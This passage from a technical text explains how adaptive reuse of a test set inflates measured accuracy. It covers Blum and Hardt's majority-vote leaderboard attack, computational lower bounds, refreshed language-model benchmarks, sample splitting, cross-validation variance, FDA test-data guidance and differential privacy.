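Developers rarely fix a thousand models in advance. Adaptive reuse is more common. In Blum and Hardt's model of it, each new classifier depends on all the earlier ones and their scores:

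$$f_{i+1} = \mathcal{A}\big((f_1, R_1),\ (f_2, R_2),\ \ldots,\ (f_i, R_i)\big),$$

where $R_i$ is the score that the developer received for classifier $f_i$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is everything the developer does with the record so far. It may stand for one person, an automatic search, or a whole research community. The developer can no longer treat $f_1, \ldots, f_k$ as a list of fixed classifiers and apply the union bound to it.

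But the union bound does apply to a longer list, which contains every classifier the developer might build. Suppose the developer learns only whether the latest classifier beat the best one so far, "yes" or "no". The first classifier $f_1$ is fixed. The developer might then build either of two classifiers, one for each reply. After two replies there are four candidates, and after $b$ replies there are $2^b$. These classifiers form a tree with $f_1$ at the root and one branch for each reply. The tree depends on the developer's habits, training data and ideas, none of which depend on the test set. Every classifier in the tree is therefore fixed in the sense of the proof, and the test set determines only which path the developer takes. Nobody could write the tree down, but the proof uses only the number of classifiers in it.

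The 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues gives the general version, which takes one line to prove. Let $F(S)$ be the feedback from test set $S$, and let $Y$ be the set of all values that the feedback could take. For each $y$ in $Y$, let $B(y)$ be the set of test sets that would mislead the developer after feedback $y$, because the classifier built in response to $y$ has a test error at least $t$ away from its population error. That classifier is fixed once $y$ is, so Hoeffding's inequality gives $\Pr[S \in B(y)] \le \beta$, with $\beta = 2e^{-2nt^2}$. If the developer is in fact misled, then $S$ lies in $B(y)$ for the $y$ that occurred, and hence

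$$\Pr[S \in B(F(S))] \;\le\; \sum_{y \in Y}\Pr[S \in B(y)] \;\le\; |Y|\,\beta.$$

If $b$ bits are enough to write down the feedback, then $Y$ has at most $2^b$ members, and the margin for the final classifier is

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Under this bound, called the description-length bound, each bit of feedback widens the margin exactly as much as doubling the number of fixed classifiers would. Dwork and colleagues compare it to Occam's razor, the principle that short hypotheses generalize better. Here the hypothesis can be any length, but the record of what its designer learned from the test set must be short.

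A yes-or-no reply is one bit, but an exact score is more. On $n$ examples a test error can take $n+1$ values, which is about 13.3 bits for $n = 10{,}000$. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, count accordingly at most $(n+1)^k$ possible records after $k$ exact scores. For 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the margins are:

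| Feedback before the final classifier | Possible records | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 yes-or-no replies | 1,024 | 2.3 |
| 100 yes-or-no replies | about $10^{30}$ | 6.0 |
| 1,000 yes-or-no replies | about $10^{301}$ | 18.7 |
| 10 exact scores | about $10^{40}$ | 6.9 |
| 100 exact scores | about $10^{400}$ | 21.5 |

After 1,000 exact scores, the formula gives a margin of 68 points, which is too wide to be a useful guarantee. The margin for 1,000 classifiers fixed in advance was only 2.3 points. The difference arises because this formula has the number of rounds under the square root, while the formula for fixed classifiers has only the logarithm of the number of classifiers there.

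A long series of replies can carry little information if most of them are the same. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 classifiers and at most five of the replies are "yes". There are about $8.3 \times 10^{12}$ such series, so recording one takes 43 bits instead of 1,000, and the margin falls from 18.7 points to 4.1. Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard based on this way of counting.

However, $b$ must count all the information about the test set that reaches the developer. A developer who reads fifty misclassified test examples learns far more than the score, so $b$ must include the bits in those examples too.

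### A majority vote that gains $\sqrt{k/n}$

Blum and Hardt describe a procedure, the boosting attack, which shows that the union bound over such a large tree is not far too pessimistic, at least in the worst case. The attack requires no knowledge of the subject.

Let the true labels be fair coin flips that have nothing to do with the inputs, so that every classifier has a population accuracy of 50%. An analyst then does the following:

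1. Make $k$ random classifiers, each of which assigns every possible input a label by coin flip and sticks to it.
2. Submit each one and see whether its test accuracy is above or below 50%.
3. Keep the classifiers that scored above 50%, and reverse every prediction of those that scored below.
4. Submit a final classifier that takes the majority vote of all $k$.

To see what happens, write labels and predictions as $+1$ and $-1$, and let $u_j(x_i)$ be the prediction of classifier $j$ on test example $i$. Define its agreement with the true labels as

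$$a_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n u_j(x_i)\,y_i,$$

which equals twice its accuracy minus 1. Each term is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so $a_j$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, and is close to normal for large $n$. Keeping or reversing the classifier replaces $a_j$ by $|a_j|$. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, standard deviations. After step 3, each classifier is therefore right on a given test example with probability of about $\tfrac12 + 0.40/\sqrt n$. For 10,000 examples that is 50.4%.

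An advantage of 0.4 points is tiny, but the vote adds up $k$ of them. On a given test example the votes are independent, since the decision to keep or reverse a classifier depends only on that classifier's own predictions. The number of right votes minus the number of wrong ones has a mean of $0.80\,k/\sqrt n$ and a standard deviation of about $\sqrt k$. The mean grows faster than the standard deviation, and the probability that the majority is right is

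$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\tfrac{k}{n}}\right) \approx \frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and the approximation holds while $k$ is well below $n$.

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $k = 1{,}000$, the final classifier scores 60% on the test set. Its accuracy on the population is still exactly 50%, because the scores carried information only about the 10,000 test labels. The gap is 20 times the standard deviation of the test error for a classifier chosen independently of the test set.

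Blum and Hardt's version discards the classifiers with accuracy below 50% instead of reversing them. The majority vote of the remaining 500 or so has an accuracy of 57% on the test set. They simulated this method with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. As the number of submissions grew, the vote's error on those 4,000 labels fell further below one half, while its error on the other 8,000 stayed near one half.

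All 1,000 random classifiers are fixed in advance, and with 95% confidence every one of their test errors lies within 2.3 points of the truth. Only the last classifier, the vote, depends on the test set, so a single round of adaptation is enough to make a test error misleading. The analyst used only one bit from each score, namely which side of 50% it fell on, or 1,000 bits in all. For 1,000 bits the description-length bound gave a margin of 18.7 points, and the vote's test error is off by 10. In general the bound is about $0.59\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ bits and the vote's test error is off by about $0.32\sqrt{k/n}$, so no proof that covers every analyst could improve the bound by a factor of two.

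An analyst can use the exact scores to raise the final score from 60% to 62.4%, by weighting each vote in proportion to how far its classifier's score is from 50%. Feldman and colleagues prove that essentially this weighting is optimal among methods that submit uniformly random predictions and then decide each label separately. They also show that the gain is smaller when there are many classes.

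Rounding the published scores, a common precaution, hardly helps. Blum and Hardt's theorem requires the scores to be accurate only to within $1/\sqrt n$. The competition company Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which would matter only on a test set of more than ten billion examples. Even rounding to whole percentage points would not stop the vote on 10,000 examples. About two thirds of the random classifiers would have a published score of exactly 50%, and an analyst who ignored them and used the rest would still reach about 61%.

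This can happen without anyone intending an attack, through analysis that sounds reasonable. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which an analyst has $n$ records of $d$ attributes, all pure noise, and wants a linear score that tends to be high on the population. The analyst checks whether each attribute's sample average is positive or negative, then adds up all the attributes with matching signs and equal weights. On the sample, the score's expected value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\sqrt{d/n}$ standard deviations, or 0.25 for 1,000 attributes and 10,000 records, while its true expected value is zero. The same expression appears inside $\Phi$ above, for the same reason. The statistician David Freedman had published a related warning in 1983. In his simulation, an analyst selects the variables that look significant and then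 fits a regression to them on the same data, and the regression shows significant relationships where none exist.

### Recovering the labels from exact scores

If the analyst can change individual predictions and see exact scores, a simpler procedure recovers the test labels themselves. The analyst submits the label 0 for every test example and notes the number of mistakes. Next, the analyst changes the prediction for one example to 1 and submits again. If the number of mistakes falls by one, the true label of that example is 1, and if it rises by one, the true label is 0. Doing this for every example takes $n+1$ scores in all, after which the analyst knows every label and can submit a perfect list. (The last score is in fact unnecessary, because the initial count of mistakes already reveals how many labels are 1.)

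The procedure is slow to pay off. With 10,000 examples and labels that are fair coin flips, these are the test accuracies that the three strategies reach after a given number of scores, when the truth is always 50%:

| Scores seen | Best of the random classifiers | Majority vote with reversals | One label at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |
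| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 100% |

The majority vote gives higher test accuracy than recovering labels one at a time until about 3,800 scores. It is also harder to prevent. Changing one prediction in 10,000 moves the accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point, so rounding to a tenth of a point hides the change, but the vote still works with much coarser rounding. Recovering labels one at a time also requires the analyst to change the prediction on a particular test example, which participants can do in a competition where they submit a list of labels, but developers generally can't do when they submit a classifier to be run on hidden inputs.

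The labels can be recovered from fewer scores. Feldman and colleagues point out that this is an old problem in combinatorics, which Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied in 1963, and that order $n/\log n$ exact scores are both sufficient and necessary. Recovering the 10,000 unknown labels takes at least 753 scores, because the labels amount to 10,000 bits and each score supplies at most 13.3.

Nikolov and Lucas describe an analyst who has recovered the test examples as well as their labels, and who then asks what fraction of the population appears in the recovered list. The estimate from the test set is 100%, but for a large population the true fraction is practically zero, so the error is close to the largest possible.

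### How the required test set grows with $k$

The number of test examples needed to estimate the accuracy of $k$ classifiers to within $t$ depends on whether the classifiers are fixed in advance. If they are, the union bound gives $n = \ln(2k/\delta)/(2t^2)$, which is of order $\log k$. If an adaptive analyst sees raw scores, the majority vote alone gains more than $t$ unless $n$ is at least about $k/(\pi^2t^2)$. At an accuracy of one percentage point, 1,000 classifiers require 53,000 examples if fixed in advance and at least about a million if the analyst is adaptive. A million classifiers require 87,500 and at least about a billion, respectively.

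A test set that grows in proportion to $k$ is no smaller, in order of magnitude, than a fresh test set for every classifier would be in total. The 2014 paper by Dwork and colleagues makes this comparison, then proves that a test set whose size is of order $\sqrt k$, apart from logarithmic factors, is enough if the organizer adds suitable random noise to each score before releasing it. This holds even for an analyst who adapts at every step.

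| Use of the test set | Order of the required size | Cost of testing 100 times as many classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| All classifiers fixed in advance | $\log k$ | about 23,000 more examples, at one point and 95% confidence |
| Adaptive, with noisy scores | $\sqrt k$ | about 10 times as many examples |
| Adaptive, with raw scores | $k$ | about 100 times as many examples |

No practical method of releasing scores can reduce the number of examples needed in the adaptive case to order $\log k$ for every analyst and every population. Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no computationally efficient method can use $n$ examples to accurately answer slightly more than $n^3$ adaptively chosen questions. Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered this limit to order $n^2$ in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False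 Discovery*. An efficient method therefore needs at least order $\sqrt k$ examples to answer $k$ questions, which matches what noisy scores achieve up to logarithmic factors. As So (2017) observes in the lecture notes *Leaderboards*, this is exponentially worse than the order $\log k$ of the non-adaptive case.

The questions in these theorems are statistical queries. Each one specifies a yes-or-no property of a single example, and the task is to estimate how common that property is in the population. A classifier's error is a statistical query in which the property is "the classifier gets this example wrong". If every true label in the population is 0, any statistical query is also the error of some classifier, because a classifier that outputs 1 exactly when an input has the property has an error rate equal to the property's frequency. A limit on answering arbitrary statistical queries is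 therefore also a limit on estimating the error of arbitrary classifiers.

### How the lower bounds work

Both proofs construct a population and an analyst that together defeat any efficient method of answering. The population has $2{,}000n$ members, each consisting of a serial number and a secret encryption key. The test set is a random sample of $n$ of them. The analyst knows the whole population, including the keys, but not which members are in the sample. The answering method has access only to the sample.

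For every query, the analyst assigns each member of the population a value of $+1$ or $-1$, encrypts it with that member's key, and asks for the population average of the values. The answering method has the keys of only its $n$ sample members, so it can read their values, but the remaining values are indistinguishable from noise to any efficient algorithm. An efficient method's answers can therefore depend only on the values of the sample members, which is what the analyst needs to find out who is in the sample.

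To do this, the analyst uses a fingerprinting code, a tool that cryptographers developed against piracy. The code gives every buyer of a film a copy with its own pattern of small marks. Several buyers may splice their copies together to disguise the source, but wherever all their copies carry the same mark, the pirated copy must carry it too. The patterns are chosen so that the seller can still identify a guilty buyer from the spliced copy. In the proof, the marks are the values $+1$ and $-1$, the sample members are the pirates, and the series of answers is the pirated copy. An accurate answering method must follow the rule about shared marks, because if every member of the population has the value $+1$, the average is 1 and the answer must be close to it. The analyst can therefore trace the answers back to members of the sample.

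After identifying a member, the analyst sets its value to 0 in all later queries, which shrinks the effective sample. In Hardt and Ullman's proof, this continues until at most 500 members of the sample remain unidentified. The analyst then marks either no members of the population or a random 1/500 of them, and asks how common the mark is. Even in the second case, there is a fair chance that none of the remaining sample members is marked. If so, the answering method cannot distinguish the two cases and must be wrong in at least one of them.

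The difference between $n^3$ and $n^2$ comes from the codes. An ordinary fingerprinting code requires about $n^2$ queries and is guaranteed to identify only one member of the sample, so Hardt and Ullman repeat it about $n$ times. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive code, in which each new pattern can depend on the answers so far. They compare it to a broadcaster tracing pirates who copy a television series episode by episode, and canceling each pirate's subscription as soon as it identifies them. Such a code identifies the whole sample with on the order of $n^2$ queries in total.

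Steinke and Ullman also show that the failure is severe. Their queries have answers between $-1$ and $1$, so a method that always answers 0 is never off by more than 1. No efficient method can reliably stay within 0.99 of the truth, even if it only has to do so on 51% of the queries.

### What the lower bounds assume

The encryption requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography assumes that they exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. Hardt and Ullman have a second version of their theorem that doesn't need this assumption, but it applies only to what they call natural methods, whose answers depend on a query only through its values on the sample. Reporting the test error, with or without added noise, is a natural method.

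The word "efficient" also matters because, given unlimited computing time, a method exists for which the test set need grow only slightly faster than $\log k$, as the 2014 paper by Dwork and colleagues shows. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of features in the data. But Steinke and Ullman prove, without any assumption about cryptography, that if the number of yes-or-no features per example is of order $n^2$, no method can accurately answer order $n^2$ adaptive queries, however long it runs. Hardt and Ullman mention genetic studies, with a few hundred patients and millions of positions in the genome, as an example of data with far more features than examples.

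The data must also have enough features for the sample to miss most of the population. If each example consists of ten yes-or-no features, only 1,024 different examples exist, and a test set of a million contains them in almost exactly the same proportions as the population, which leaves almost nothing to overfit. In general, with $d$ yes-or-no features and a test set of size $n$, $2^d$ must grow faster than any fixed power of $n$. Both papers call this requirement mild, and it clearly holds for photographs and text.

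The analyst in these proofs is harder to accept as a model of anyone who tunes classifiers. Dwork and colleagues note in their 2015 paper that the lower bounds concern an adversary who knows the true distribution of the data. A developer with that knowledge would not need a test set, because they could calculate the population error of any classifier. The adversary also chooses queries only to expose the sample. The theorems thus rule out an efficient method that is safe against every possible analyst, but they leave open whether a better one exists for analysts who know no more than the answering method does. The majority vote, by contrast, works for someone who knows nothing about the population, and it shows that raw scores alone can mislead such a person by order $\sqrt{k/n}$.

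## Fresh test data, sample splitting and cross-validation

The majority vote's test error is misleading because the same examples provide the feedback used to build the classifier and then measure its error. The oldest remedy is to test each classifier on examples that played no part in producing it. This restores the full guarantee that holds for a fixed classifier, but it requires more labelled data.

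### A new sample for every decision

Suppose a developer tests $f_1$ on a sample $S_1$, uses the score to design $f_2$, and then collects a new sample $S_2$ to test it. The classifier $f_2$ depends on $S_1$, but $S_2$ is independent of everything that happened before anyone drew it. For any particular outcome of $S_1$, then, $f_2$ is a fixed classifier and Hoeffding's inequality applies:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\varepsilon_{S_2}(f_2)-\varepsilon(f_2)| \ge t \;\big|\; S_1\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

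The right-hand side does not depend on $S_1$, so the bound also holds without conditioning on $S_1$, and the same argument works for any number of rounds. On a fresh sample of 10,000 examples, the majority vote that scored 60% would score about 50%.

The cost of labeling fresh test data grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Measuring 100 adaptively chosen classifiers to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence that all 100 intervals hold, takes about 41,500 new examples per classifier, or 4.15 million in all. If the developer fixed the 100 classifiers in advance, a single set of 41,500 would be enough. At ten cents a label, the total would fall from $415,000 to about $4,150.

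A new test sample must also come from the same population as the old one, and a larger budget does not guarantee this. Photographs collected a year later, from other websites and with other annotators, come from a slightly different population. A lower score on the new photographs may then reflect distribution shift instead of adaptive overfitting, as with the rebuilt ImageNet test set.

### Benchmarks that keep adding questions

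Collecting new questions has another advantage for testing language models. A question written after a model's training ended cannot be in its training data, so it need not be kept secret. According to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench keeps collecting problems from three competition websites and records their release dates, so that evaluators can use only problems newer than a model's training data. However, models with different cutoff dates then have different valid test sets. A fair comparison of two models has to use problems newer than both cutoffs, and the newer the models, the fewer such problems there are.

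Other benchmarks replace questions on a schedule. LiveBench, which draws on recent mathematics competitions, papers and news articles, replaces about a sixth of its questions every month, as *Position* (2026) describes, so a full turnover takes roughly six months. Each update therefore keeps five sixths of the old questions. If tuning has inflated a model's score on the old questions by three points, its score on the updated benchmark will still be inflated by two and a half points.

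New test questions can soon stop being useful. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions held that year and confirmed that contamination had affected earlier benchmarks. A later paper from the same project, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), reports retiring many of its competition benchmarks because scores were close to the maximum or because of contamination concerns. One of these used the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had been retired by May of that year, when the paper appeared.

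Fresh test sets are also often small. On 162 problems, the 95% confidence interval for a model with 50% accuracy extends about eight points either way. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) notes that RealTimeQA, a benchmark of news questions, has only about ten questions per release, too few to estimate accuracy precisely. Several projects try to reduce the cost of writing more questions. *LiveClin* (2026), a medical benchmark, reports that a workflow combining AI with human experts was cheaper than human authors alone and produced harder questions. *JFinBench* (2026) takes its questions from Japanese financial certification exams. It uses exams held in 2026, whereas earlier benchmarks used exams from 2013 to 2023, and it includes a pipeline for adding later exams.

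*LiveSearch* (2026) fully automates the refresh. Its questions about financial data have fixed wording, and a program computes the correct answers from live sources every day. Over three days, the correct answers to 70% of the questions changed, so memorized answers soon become useless. Changing the answers protects against contamination much better than against adaptive reuse, because a developer can still adapt a search agent to these particular questions.

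A drop in scores on newer questions is hard to interpret. *LiveK12Bench* (2026), a benchmark of school examinations, compares 358 questions from around June 2025 with a set from March 2026 that has the same mix of subjects and formats. It treats the comparison as a natural experiment on contamination, and says that refreshing the questions reduces contamination without eliminating it. But one year's exams may be harder than another's. *LiveClin* attributes the pattern in its scores both to contamination, which inflates scores on old cases, and to outdated medical knowledge, which lowers them on new ones. Outdated knowledge is a real weakness that would matter to a doctor using the model, and it is unrelated to test-set reuse.

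### Splitting one sample

If a developer collects all the examples at once and divides them at random, every part is a sample from the same population. This avoids the problem of drawing from that population twice.

In the simplest version of sample splitting, the developer chooses a classifier on a validation part and estimates its error on a test part. Suppose 1,000 classifiers label by coin flip, and the developer splits 10,000 examples into halves. The best classifier will score about 52.3% on the validation half. Its test score will be within about 1.4 points of 50%, 95% of the time, because the test half had no influence on the choice. Splitting corrects the estimate of the chosen classifier's accuracy, but it cannot show whether the developer chose the best one.

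The test part can serve only once, so a developer who expects to make several decisions must divide it further. The table gives the results for 10,000 test examples:

| Single-use test sets | Examples in each | Exact 95% interval at 5% test error | Hoeffding margin for one set | Hoeffding margin if all must hold at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 4.58% to 5.45% | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
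| 5 | 2,000 | 4.09% to 6.05% | 3.0 points | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.73% to 6.54% | 4.3 points | 5.5 points |

Splitting the test data into ten sets makes each confidence interval about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times as wide. It also makes it harder to tell which of two classifiers is better. On 10,000 examples, 100 errors that only A made and 50 that only B made were very strong evidence that B was better. On 1,000 examples the same rates give 10 and 5, and fair coin flips split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time. A developer who tests A on one set and B on the next also loses the benefit of pairing, but can recover it by running A on B's set, since A is independent of that set too.

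Whether it is better to split the 10,000 examples or to reuse all of them depends on how much each score reveals. Suppose the developer wants a guarantee for the $k$-th classifier. With $k$ single-use sets, its margin is $\sqrt{k\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. If the developer instead tests every classifier on all $n$ examples and learns $r$ bits from each of the first $k-1$ scores, the description-length bound gives

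$$\sqrt{\frac{(k-1)\,r\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The two margins are equal when $r = \log_2(2/\delta)$, which is 5.3 bits at 95% confidence, whatever $k$ is. A score in whole percentage points can carry up to 6.7 bits, so splitting gives a better guarantee if the developer wants to see such scores. If yes-or-no replies are enough, reuse is better. For the tenth classifier, reuse then gives a margin of 2.2 points, compared with 4.3 for splitting.

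A used test set can still serve as validation data. Dive into Deep Learning recommends keeping several test sets and, after each benchmark round, demoting the one just used to a validation set. With ten sets of 1,000 examples, the developer would have 9,000 extra validation examples by the last round. But a set that has guided a choice cannot serve as a test set for any classifier that resulted from that choice.

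Prediction competitions use the same division. The organizer hides the test labels and splits the test examples into two parts. During the competition, participants see their scores on one part, the public leaderboard. Each participant selects a few submissions, and at the end the organizer ranks these by their scores on the other part, the private leaderboard. The public part serves as a validation set that all participants share. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the majority vote improved only on the public part.

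The final submissions do not depend on the private part, so the union bound covers them, but the winner's score is the best of many. With 1,000 final submissions and 8,000 private examples, the 95% margin is 2.6 points, compared with 1.5 for a single classifier. If the organizer keeps accepting submissions after the competition and shows their private scores, the private part also becomes a validation set.

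### What cross-validation estimates

With only a few hundred labelled examples, every example kept for testing is a serious loss to training. Cross-validation uses each example for both purposes, though never for the same classifier:

1. Divide the $n$ examples at random into $K$ equal parts, called folds (ten is a common choice).
2. Train a classifier on all the folds except the first, and count its errors on the first.
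3. Do the same for every other fold, training a new classifier from scratch each time.
4. Divide the total number of errors by $n$.

Each of the $K$ classifiers is independent of the fold it is tested on, so its error on that fold is an unbiased estimate of its population error. The average of the $K$ errors is therefore an unbiased estimate of the training algorithm's average population error with $n(K-1)/K$ training examples. The developer usually goes on to use a different classifier, which is trained on all $n$ examples and has not been tested on any fold.

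Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for linear models fitted by ordinary least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population. It does not track the error of the particular model being evaluated, so the estimate need not be high when the training sample happens to be a bad one. They show that the same is true of most popular estimates of prediction error, including the bootstrap, which resamples the data. The average is the right quantity for comparing two training algorithms, but a hospital about to install one particular classifier needs that classifier's own error, and estimating it requires examples that nobody used to train it.

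### Why the folds are dependent

The usual justification for a confidence interval from a separate test set of $n$ examples doesn't apply to the $n$ losses from cross-validation, because each example tests one classifier and helps to train the other $K-1$. With ten folds, any two of the training sets have eight ninths of their examples in common.

In an extreme case, half of all papayas are tasty, and the training algorithm labels every papaya with the more common taste in the training data. Any such classifier has a population error of 50%. If a sample of ten papayas has five tasty ones, and cross-validation uses ten folds of one papaya each, then leaving out a tasty papaya leaves four tasty and five not, so the classifier predicts "not tasty" and is wrong. When the papaya left out is not tasty, the classifier predicts "tasty" and is wrong again, so the cross-validation error is 100%.

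| Tasty papayas among the ten | Probability | Cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.6% | 100% |
| 4 or 6 | 41.0% | 40% |
| 3 or 7 | 23.4% | 30% |
| 2 or 8 | 8.8% | 20% |
| 1 or 9 | 2.0% | 10% |
| 0 or 10 | 0.2% | 0% |

The average over all rows is exactly 50%, so the estimate is unbiased. Its variance is 0.087, but the usual formula for independent losses gives 0.018 on average, about a fifth of that. When all ten predictions are wrong, the formula gives a variance of zero.

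Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved that no formula can repair this in general. Their paper's title states the result: *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*. Let each loss have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, let two losses in the same fold have covariance $\omega$ and two in different folds covariance $\gamma$, and let $m$ be the size of a fold. The variance of the cross-validation error is then

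$$\frac{1}{n}\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma.$$

The data provide squares and products of losses for estimating this variance. The expected square of a loss is $\sigma^2+\mu^2$, the expected product of two losses from the same fold is $\omega+\mu^2$, and the expected product of two losses from different folds is $\gamma+\mu^2$. Combining them with the weights in the formula gives the variance plus $\mu^2$, because the three weights add up to 1. Removing the extra $\mu^2$ requires a quantity whose expected value is exactly $\mu^2$, such as the product of two independent losses, but a single run of cross-validation contains no independent losses. An ordinary test set contains them, which is why the usual formula works there.

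The theorem rules out estimators that are unbiased for every population, but a biased one may still be useful. Bates and colleagues find that standard cross-validation intervals can contain the true error far less often than their stated confidence level, and propose measuring the uncertainty with a second layer of cross-validation. The procedure sets one fold aside, runs cross-validation on the others, and compares the estimate with the error on the fold set aside. The squared difference includes both the uncertainty of the estimate and the sampling error of the single fold. That sampling error is easy to estimate, so the procedure subtracts it, then averages over all folds and many random divisions of the data. In many of their examples where the standard intervals fail, the new ones have about the right coverage. The procedure is computationally demanding, since with ten folds a direct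 implementation trains 100 classifiers for each random division.

### Choosing settings inside cross-validation

Developers also use cross-validation to choose hyperparameters, running it once for each setting and keeping the setting with the lowest error. Reporting that lowest error as the resulting classifier's performance is a mistake, as it was with the best of the 1,000 guessers, because the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low.

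Varma and Simon (2006) measured the effect in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*. They simulated datasets in which the two classes did not differ, so every classifier had a true error of 50%, and tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation. The lowest cross-validation error was under 30% on 38% of the datasets for a support vector machine and on 18.5% for shrunken centroids. On independent test data, the tuned classifiers did no better than chance.

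Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that the problem also occurs when the data are not pure noise. They found that overfitting the selection criterion often has an effect as large as the difference between learning algorithms, so a published comparison can favour whichever algorithm had more settings to tune.

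The standard remedy is nested cross-validation, which differs from the interval method of Bates and colleagues, although both have two layers. The outer loop holds out one fold at a time. An inner cross-validation on the remaining data chooses the setting. The developer then trains a classifier with that setting on all the remaining data and tests it on the held-out fold, which had no influence on the choice. Varma and Simon found that the nested estimate came very close to the error on independent data.

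With 20 settings, five outer folds and five inner ones, nested cross-validation takes 505 training runs, compared with 100 for simple cross-validation. Different outer folds may lead to different settings, so the result estimates the error of the whole tuning and training procedure, not of any one classifier. Every step that uses the labels, including feature selection, has to go inside the loop. The outer losses are as dependent as in ordinary cross-validation, so the variance problem remains. Nesting protects only against choices made in the inner loop. A developer who redesigns the algorithm after a disappointing estimate and reruns the procedure on the same data is again reusing the data adaptively.

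### What the FDA asks of device makers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices that use machine learning, and it publishes non-binding recommendations on how makers should keep test data separate. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency asks makers to describe the controls that isolate test data from the development process. It also recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites may be appropriate. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalizing it a priority for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

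A separate FDA guidance covers plans for modifying a device after approval. Its December 2024 text defined test data as independent of the data used for training and tuning. The FDA calls a validation set "tuning data" because it uses "validation" for something else. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

The request for different sites addresses distribution shift, which independence alone does not. A random split of one hospital's patients would satisfy the fixed-classifier proof, but the guarantee would cover only that hospital's patients. Three sites are still a small sample of hospitals. If a test set has 1,000 images from each of three hospitals, and the losses within a hospital have a correlation of just 0.01, the variance of the test error is eleven times what it would be with 3,000 independent images, so the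 test set is only as precise as one with about 270 independent images.

The FDA gives its most detailed advice on reusing test data in *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), its final guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images. The agency acknowledges that such data are hard to acquire, but discourages repeated use of a test set because an algorithm may become tuned to it, implicitly or explicitly. If a maker does reuse cases, the FDA advises drawing them at random from a larger database that grows over time, limiting how often each case is used, and releasing only summary results outside the assessment team. It gives no number for the limit. It also wants a log of every access to the data, including results that the maker never reported to the agency. The theory supports logging unreported results, since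 the union bound has to count those tests too.

The FDA's companion guidance on studies with human readers makes an exception that also fits the theory. Under this guidance, new readers who do not know the earlier results may be enough to justify reusing the same cases if the maker has not trained the algorithm between the two tests, as when only the style of its on-screen prompts has changed.

Both guidances recommend that makers who reuse data report results separately for reused and never-used cases, so that reviewers can look for signs of tuning. They acknowledge that the intervals for these subsets will be wider, and the check is rather weak. Suppose a device errs on 28 of 700 reused cases (4%) and 21 of 300 new ones (7%). The 95% margin of error on this three-point difference is 3.2 points, so the difference could reflect either tuning or chance.

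## Methods that let a test set be reused

The FDA advises releasing only summary results but provides no way to calculate how much a summary reveals about the test set. Since 2014, theorists have designed procedures that include such a calculation. Only the procedure has access to the test set. A developer submits a classifier and gets back a noisy, coarse or partly withheld version of its test error. There is a proven limit on how far these answers can be from the population errors, however the developer uses them.

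### Differential privacy

The majority vote worked because every exact score depended slightly on every test label. If swapping any one test papaya for another had hardly changed the answers the developer received, it would also have hardly changed the classifier the developer built from them, so that classifier could not fit any test papaya much better than it fits a new one.

Differential privacy, which computer scientists introduced in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a database, makes "hardly" precise. A randomized procedure $M$ has a privacy loss of at most $\rho$ if, for any two test sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example, and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

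$$\Pr[M(S)\in O] \le e^{\rho}\,\Pr[M(S')\in O].$$

A looser version adds a tiny constant $\delta$ to the right-hand side, to allow for rare exceptions.

An exact score does not meet this definition. If replacing one example turns 500 errors in 10,000 into 501, the output "5.00%" is certain with one test set and impossible with the other. Adding random noise to the score solves the problem. The probability density of Laplace noise with scale $b$ falls by a factor of $e$ over each distance $b$ from zero. Replacing one of the $n$ test examples moves the test error by at most $1/n$, so it changes the density of any published score by a factor of at most $e^{1/(nb)}$, and the privacy loss is $1/(nb)$. For 10,000 examples and a noise scale of one percentage point, the privacy loss is 0.01, so replacing a test example makes any published score at most about 1% more likely.

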